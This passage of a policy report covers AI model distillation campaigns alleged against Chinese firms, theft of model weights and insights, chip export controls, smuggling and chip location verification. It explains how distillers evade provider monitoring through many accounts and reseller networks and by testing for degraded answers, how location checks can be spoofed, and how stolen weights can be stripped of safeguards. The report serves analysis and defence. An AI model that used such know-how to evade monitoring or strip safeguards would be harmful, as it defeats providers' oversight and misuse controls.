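Experts disagree somewhat about who should act first. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies could do much more on their own and "should frankly be required to". Rosen emphasises what they can't do without the government, which has classified assessments of the threat and specialists experienced in defending against states. Both can be right. Many of the failures of 2026 involved ordinary mistakes that companies can fix without secret intelligence, but vetting staff against a foreign spy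 service is much harder for a company to do alone.

Government help alone would not be enough. The United States had strong reasons to protect the designs of its F-35 fighter, which according to Ladish had cost more than $50 billion to develop. Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach others.

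## What can be taken through permitted use?

A competitor can become a paying customer of an AI company, collect enough of its model's answers, and use them to train a model of its own. The competitor doesn't need to exploit a flaw or bribe an employee, because the access point is working as its designers intended.

Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent people from collecting a model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had collected answers from its Claude models in 16 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token, that would be 64 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of a 2-terabyte model. A service that sends a million tokens per second produces that much text in about four and a half hours.

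### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a stronger model's programming skill sends that model, called the teacher, a large set of programming problems and saves its answers. The developer then discards the bad answers, for instance by running each program to see whether it works.

The developer next trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. At each step the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. The usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If training raises p from 10% to 60%, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.5. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at similar problems it has not seen.

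A student model usually learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so distillers try to obtain the teacher's reasoning too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that another model could learn from the grades.

A useful set of examples can be small. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had another OpenAI model translate them, then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models.

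Distillation is legal, and AI companies regularly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule.

### The agencies' warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, through millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

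The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax distilled programming and reasoning skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

These details make the accusations easier to check but don't prove them, and some are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year, so it can't have trained the original R1 on either, though it may have used them for later versions of its models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

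Anthropic explained its own attributions more fully. It linked accounts to the companies through internet addresses and request data. It says this information led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is stronger evidence than a list of names, but outsiders can't inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

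Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* adds the objection that the agencies provided no evidence. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to questions.

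Most of the ministry's statement defends distillation as a normal practice rather than denying that particular companies distilled particular models. The ministry also accuses the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. The accusation has some merit, but those Chinese models are largely open-weight, so using them doesn't require false accounts or getting around regional restrictions.

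Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that China's government encourages distillation, particularly to bring cheap AI to manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models. That fits the agencies' claim that the government knew about the campaigns, but doesn't show that it directed them.

### What monitoring can catch

A single request from a distiller may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Shared payment methods and simultaneous activity across accounts can also be signs of distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists others, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions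 that quickly reach their maximum usage.

Anthropic says Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, an average of roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds.

A distiller can hide better by spreading the work over more accounts. At ten requests a day each, the same 3 million requests would need 300,000 accounts. If an account costs $20 a month, monitoring would have raised the distiller's monthly bill from $70,000 to $6 million, which is still small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to train a leading model.

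Distillers can buy access from resellers, known as transfer stations, instead of managing all these accounts themselves. The resellers also hide where a request comes from. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Tests for distillation can also flag honest customers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large businesses also send many requests, so high volume alone is weak evidence of distillation. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to distillers, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones. If the company acted only on accounts that also failed a second,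 independent test of the same quality, those numbers would fall to 810 and about 100. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because an honest business that automates its work may send requests that are both numerous and repetitive.

False alarms matter because an honest customer flagged by mistake could get worse answers and not know why. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Help Net Security adds that a company can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies also say the Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

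### Conversations bought second-hand

A distiller can also obtain a model's outputs without sending it any requests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with Western models from third-party services. The AI company can observe only ordinary use, and the copying happens later on computers it doesn't control.

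Contracts can forbid customers and resellers from selling their logs, but a company would struggle to enforce those terms in other countries. However, someone who buys logs can't choose the questions or ask the teacher to try again. Many of the conversations will cover tasks the student can already do, and they usually won't include the teacher's full reasoning.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its responses. Real people wrote those questions, so their wording would vary as much as that of other traffic. Anthropic could still notice the accounts that sent them, which it cannot do when a developer trains on purchased logs.

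### How good is the copy?

A thief of the weights gets the full model, but a distiller must already have a model worth improving and the chips and engineers to train it. The distilled model may match the teacher on the skills the examples covered but fall well short on others. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

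As Anthropic warns, the copy is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, because examples of good programming don't teach it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Theft can have the same result, since a thief with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which is compatible with both views.

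Counting exchanges can't establish how much DeepSeek gained from other companies' models. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges it reported to DeepSeek. If each averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. But a small set of carefully chosen examples late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text, and DeepSeek may have collected much more from other companies' models.

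The cost figures also don't establish whether DeepSeek used distillation. The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But RAND notes that DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The low figure therefore made DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, whether or not it distilled anything.

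A better test would be whether the gap widens after American companies make distillation much harder. Developers who rely on distillation would have trouble taking the lead in any case, because they have to wait for someone else to build the teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A company can also prevent distillation of its best model by not releasing it, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

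### Ideas that fit in a conversation

The techniques behind a model can be even easier to take than its answers. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights identifies 44 ways to obtain these techniques, in nine categories. The study's twenty experts judged that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees may accidentally give a technique away in a conference talk or over drinks.

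A ten-minute spoken explanation of a technique is about 1,500 words, or 9 kilobytes of text, which is far too little for an egress limit to block. A capable listener can use the technique to train new weights without having the original ones. The explanation also doesn't have to pass through the company's network.

| What leaves the company | Illustrative size | Time at 1 megabit per second | What the recipient can do with it |
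|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days | Run the full model |
| 16 million answers | 64 gigabytes | 6 days | Improve a model they already have |
| A ten-minute explanation | 9 kilobytes | Under a tenth of a second | Improve many models they train later |

An insight's value depends little on its size. RAND gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned of it before publication could have made every later model more useful, though they would not have gained a working model.

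A stolen insight is worth much less to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they could sell it to someone who has them. It also loses its value once others discover it independently, which may take weeks or years. Some insights are visible to any customer. For example, RAND says outsiders could easily notice and copy the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

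RAND proposes five security levels for insights, using the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules about which information is sensitive, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and separate networks for different work. The highest two may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. To protect its insights, a company also has to protect its weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

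The main principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires, just as weights are protected by reducing the number of access points. It should work well for a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, since few people need to understand all of it, but it works badly for an idea that fits in one sentence, because the idea can't be divided between people. Researchers also need to discuss their work to make progress, so RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

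### What four months are worth

The better open-weight models are, the less a company gains by guarding its own models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated the gap at about four months on narrow tests and seven on simulated network attacks.

The lag also depends on whose models are compared. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood, a researcher at the America First Policy Institute, cites another Epoch estimate, in which Chinese models were on average seven months behind the American frontier between 2023 and the start of 2026. That figure does not contradict the four-month estimate, because it covers a different group of models and averages several years.

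If everyone can download an equally capable model after four months, even perfect secrecy protects a company's lead for at most four months. A thief who gets the weights after three months has them only one month early. A company therefore gains little by making the copying take longer than four months. An egress limit of about 1.5 megabits per second would make copying a 2-terabyte model take that long.

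This reduces the value of defending any one model, but defence is still worthwhile. A company that keeps releasing better models can stay four months ahead indefinitely, as long as it keeps each new one secret. If someone regularly stole its models on the first day, it would have no lead.

Four months can also make a large difference when AI is improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. The practical difference may be much greater near a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, while GPT-6 Astra, which came a few months later, succeeded every time.

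Such a lead also gives a head start to defenders who can fix their flaws quickly, but they would lose it if someone stole the weights on the first day.

The estimated four-month lag may depend on how well companies protect their models. If open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, better protection against distillation would lengthen the lag and make secrecy more valuable, but it would change little if they keep up mainly through their own research. There is disagreement about how much distillation helps, so the benefit of stopping it is also in dispute.

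### Do open weights help defenders?

An industry letter argued in July 2026 that open weights help defenders, and there are good reasons to think so. A company can run an open model on its own computers without sending details of its weaknesses to an outside provider. It can adapt the model to its own systems, and nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency. Closed models may refuse to analyse an attack because the request looks like hacking. Hugging Face relied on open models to defend itself in July.

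Open weights give attackers the same advantages as defenders. Attackers can remove the model's safeguards and use it where no provider can monitor them, and the developer can't recall it. A developer can give defenders a head start by restricting access to a closed model, but publishing the weights gives both sides the model on the same day.

If Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws is right, open weights are most likely to help organisations that search their systems thoroughly and fix what they find, and to harm those that rarely install updates.

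The effect of publishing weights also depends on who would otherwise go without a capable model. A major intelligence service can probably build, steal or buy access to one anyway, so open weights give it little but may help its smaller targets a great deal. A criminal gang with no other source of such a model gains much more. Publishing weights could therefore improve a small company's chances against a state while making it easier for gangs to attack.

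## Can access to AI chips and computing power be narrowed and monitored?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it for millions of people, or training a better one, takes thousands of advanced chips that few companies can make. A government that controls the supply of these chips can therefore limit what others do with AI without having to guard model weights. The United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China since October 2022, which now provides four years of evidence about how well such limits work.

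### Where compute passes through few hands

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, or GPUs. It also dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that no other company can do this at a comparable scale.

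The finished chips are concentrated too. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union hosted less than 5%. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's total.

| Point in the chain | Who controls it | What an observer can check there |
|---|---|---|
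| Lithography machines | ASML, for EUV | Each machine's buyer, location and servicing |
| Fabrication and packaging | Mainly TSMC | How many chips of each design it makes, and for whom |
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few other American companies | Sales, first buyers and sometimes data from chips in use |
| Cloud services | Google and a few other large operators | Customers' identities, payments and hours of use |
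| Data centres | Many owners, mostly in the United States | Buildings, deliveries and electricity use |

Access is easiest to control at the start of the supply chain, with the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make advanced chips. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by specialists, so a buyer would find it very hard to hide one. But restricting the machines takes years to reduce the chip supply and doesn't affect chips already sold. Finished chips are useful immediately and much harder to track, because they pass through server makers, distributors and resellers.

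*How to Catch a GPU* proposes an international agreement to track every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled data centre. According to the paper, secret factories for the most advanced chips are infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. Secret factories would be harder to rule out if the agreement also had to cover weaker chips, which are easier to make.

### Permission to sell

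An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences, and until 2026 it normally refused them for advanced AI chips going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed that policy in January. BIS now considers applications case by case for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The seller may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

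Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips into China. However, few may actually go there. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

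Congress may soon tighten the rules. By 4 December 2026 its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None was law yet. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, although the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly said he wants to keep Blackwell chips out of China, so the act would mostly make his current policy harder to reverse.

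The second bill, the Match Act, would require American officials to negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China, and then to impose controls on foreign companies as well. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version would let them do so with American permission. ASML has told investors to expect about a fifth of this year's revenue from China, so the Dutch government has a good deal to lose by agreeing to restrict sales.

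### Finding out where chips are

A licence covers the sale of chips, but officials must then find out whether the buyer kept them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can detect diversion through other countries but provide no means of doing so.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its servers, but a dishonest owner can prepare for the visit. In a case filed in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

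A replica can't pass a location check that requires the real chip to reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known location, such as Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its built-in identity key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

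A late reply proves much less, because a slow network also causes delays. The owner can disconnect the chip, or someone could extract its key and use it to answer from a computer in Malaysia while the chip runs in China. A missing or late reply is best treated as a reason to send an inspector.

Nvidia already sells chips that can identify themselves in this way, and it offers customers a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the program at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a single data centre in Texas had about that many a year earlier.

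Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Older chips are a gap because, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but checks identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and later chips.

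The third bill attached to the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than better paperwork, so the bill's effect depends on the rules the department writes. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the bill because it would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". That objection is weaker now that Nvidia is requiring its customers to use a similar technology.

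Chips could also enforce limits themselves. For example, a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a signed permit, or refuse to join a cluster above a certain size. No American law requires this, and the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March did not make remote shutdown compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Nvidia says its chips have no remote off switch. Such controls carry a security risk as well as a commercial one, because anyone who stole the key that signs the permits could disable chips in many countries at once.

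### Renting instead of buying

A company that can't buy chips can rent them over the internet. Until recently this was often legal for Chinese companies, and some did it on a large scale. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Tracking the chips' locations would not have revealed anything wrong, because the chips were where their owners had said they would be.

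BIS moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which weights a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

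The rule requires sellers to obtain records showing how the data centre checks its customers' identities, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of the forbidden use. This gives American chip companies a strong reason to turn away customers that give vague answers, and shifts much of the enforcement work from BIS to the industry.

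BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports listing each product, quantity and recipient.

Identity checks work well when a company signs up under its own name, but much less well when it hides behind an intermediary. When applying the threshold, BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one, but a Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Those 14,000 chips would be poorly suited to one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but adequate for serving customers or running many small experiments.

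The November rule also applies to shipments and transfers of chips, and to changes in how a data centre uses them, but not to renting them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House passed the bill in January, but it is not yet law.

The November rule withdrew a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced models. The requirement was part of a 2025 framework that the government had never enforced.

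### How much gets through

American criminal cases involve large sums. Prosecutors in the March 2026 case said that an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. According to *5G CATS* (2026), officers arrested the owner of a Californian server company on 1 October 2026 on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

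Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, which is a little under half of the median estimate but less than a fifth of the upper one, so the share of smuggling that has come to light is unknown. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had a similarly wide range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Both estimates share the weakness of extrapolating from known cases.

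Customs records show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss given the criminal cases.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That claim was hard to defend at the time and has since become harder to defend. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he faced questions about Nvidia's compliance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew.

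Legal sales could give China more compute than smuggling has. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the million chips that the January rule could allow would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. China's access to foreign compute depends at least as much on which chip exports the US government permits as on how well it enforces its remaining restrictions.

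### What smuggling costs

If we treat smuggling as the attack and enforcement as the defence, the cost ratio compares what a smuggler must spend to get chips through with what the authorities spend to stop them. Nobody has published this ratio, but a simple calculation gives an idea of how effective enforcement would have to be.

Suppose a server costs a smuggler $300,000, including shell companies and shipping, and sells in China for $450,000. If officials seize a share q of the servers on the way, the smuggler receives an average of (1 − q) × $450,000 for each one bought. The business stops paying when

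q = 1 − 300,000/450,000 = 1/3

Officials would have to seize a third of all shipments, or half if seizures made chips scarcer and raised the price to $600,000. The threat of prison also discourages smuggling, but in the cases that *5G CATS* describes, investigators reconstructed what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later, after the chips had arrived.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. Forming a new one costs little, but BIS has few staff for the task and has to investigate each one from scratch. On this evidence, smuggling has probably been cheaper than stopping it.

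Enforcement still raises the price of smuggled chips and makes their supply less reliable. In the invented example, a buyer who gets $1 billion of servers through smugglers pays an extra $500 million. Smuggled chips may also come without manufacturer support, and a buyer can't easily plan a large data centre around deliveries that may not arrive.

Rewarding whistleblowers could help enforce chip export controls at low cost. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill and sent it to the House that would give people who report illegal chip exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee who knows that a shipment is going to China could then earn more by reporting it than by keeping quiet.

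Location verification could matter more. Like an egress limit on weights, it doesn't require the defender to know which route the attacker used. If a customer in Malaysia has bought 1,000 chips and only 900 reply from nearby, 100 are unaccounted for, however many shell companies handled them. Checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing, while a smuggler would have to defeat security hardware rather than fill in a false form. The weak point is that a method of extracting keys from one chip might work on every chip of the same design.

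None of this helps much with chips sold before monitoring began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments start tracking these chips now and pay universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centres. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to visit, but concentrating the chips would also make them easier to sabotage.

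### When less compute is enough

Even perfect control of chips would not keep a given capability scarce for ever, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts that money into a number of operations, and fₐ converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

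Rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, so the largest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would take 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the price of each operation also halves every two years, as it did for AI chips between 2006 and 2021, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $310,000 after four years.

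Estimates differ considerably on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold fall each year. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

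The difference matters for any rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum. The 750 chips that a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November rule would together perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after four years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
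| 1.8-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks |
| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5 days |

As efficiency improves, a limit that rules out a training run today could permit it within a few years. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would have to monitor many more customers, eventually including ordinary businesses and universities. Narrowing access works while a dangerous task needs a cluster that few people own, but it gets steadily harder as smaller clusters become sufficient.

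The performance effect works in the other direction. After four years of threefold annual improvement, a developer that still has 10²⁶ operations can achieve results that would once have taken 8.1 × 10²⁷. The leaders' computing budgets are also growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Which effect matters more depends on the danger. If the worry is that a small group could use AI to design a biological weapon, the absolute level of ability matters, and the leaders' progress helps only if they use it to build defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest doing this, for instance in cybersecurity, but warn that biotechnology may heavily favour attackers. If the worry is a rival state's military or economic power, relative strength matters, and controls on chips can preserve a lead as long as the leader's own compute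 keeps growing.

The simplest version of this model assumes that everyone learns about efficiency improvements at the same time. In practice, a company may keep its algorithmic insights secret, which slows the access effect. If others steal those insights, the effect speeds up again, so protecting them poorly also undermines controls on chips.

### Many chips, few weights

AI chips are hard to protect mainly because there are millions of them and they are small enough to move by van. Model weights are stored in far fewer places, and a company can restrict access to them, but a thief needs to copy them only once to have the full set.

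Losing some chips is much less serious than losing model weights. A country that smuggles 1,000 chips gets only the computing power of those chips, and has to smuggle another 1,000 to double it. A control that stops two-thirds of shipments is therefore still roughly two-thirds effective, whereas one that stops two out of three attempts to steal weights has failed.

Smuggled chips also matter less as the world's stock grows. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about three times Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Chips need electricity and maintenance too, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that data centres replace their servers every three to six years. Smugglers therefore have to keep bringing in chips to maintain the same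 amount of computing power.

Controls on chips can also limit the damage some thieves can do with stolen weights. In the earlier example, ten chips were enough to run one copy of a 2-terabyte model, and no export control will keep ten chips from a determined criminal gang. Running 1,000 copies at once, to serve a large economy or attack many networks, would take 10,000 chips. A state that already has hundreds of thousands of chips could do this without smuggling in more.

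## Would well-defended data centres calm rivalry between states or sharpen it?

Guards, fences and limits on outgoing data are defensive by Jervis's test, which classifies a weapon by whether it can enter an enemy's land. A company that makes its weights harder to steal takes nothing from another country. But a rival state may still worry about what the company is building inside the data centre.

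### What a rival can see

A rival can often recognise the protection around AI infrastructure as defensive without knowing what it protects. Satellite images can show walls, cooling equipment and air-defence batteries, but not whether the chips inside are running a chatbot, designing medicines or searching sonar recordings for submarines. The owner could also quickly switch many of those chips to another task.

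A strongly defended data centre probably fits the one of Jervis's four worlds in which defence has the advantage but is hard to tell from offence. States in that world can often be safe enough, but only if they can survive a rival's lead while they respond. Being able to catch up in two years will do little to reassure leaders who believe that the first state with a sufficiently capable model could disarm the others.

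Better protection against theft can also cause alarm. A state that can steal its rival's best model every few months never falls far behind. If the rival prevents these thefts, the state can no longer rely on them to keep up, and sabotage becomes more attractive.

### Submarines, shields and factories

Nuclear strategists usually regard missile submarines as stabilising and missile defence as destabilising, because missile defence weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. But in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, denied that missile defence could cause an arms race. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such systems on both sides.

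Fortifying a data centre could calm rivalry or sharpen it, depending on what the data centre is used for. If an army relies on AI to detect attacks and pass on orders, its data centres are like command posts. Leaving them exposed gives an enemy a reason to start a war by destroying them, so protecting them should make a crisis calmer. But the same data centre, or another, could be developing a way to find the other side's submarines or shoot down its missiles. Fortifying it would then protect work that threatens the other side's forces, and the other side would have reason to object.

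A factory is often a closer comparison than either, because a data centre that trains models produces military power rather than holding it ready for use. Rivals can wait to see what an ordinary factory makes, but they are less willing to wait when it might produce a decisive weapon, especially if they won't be able to reach the factory later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

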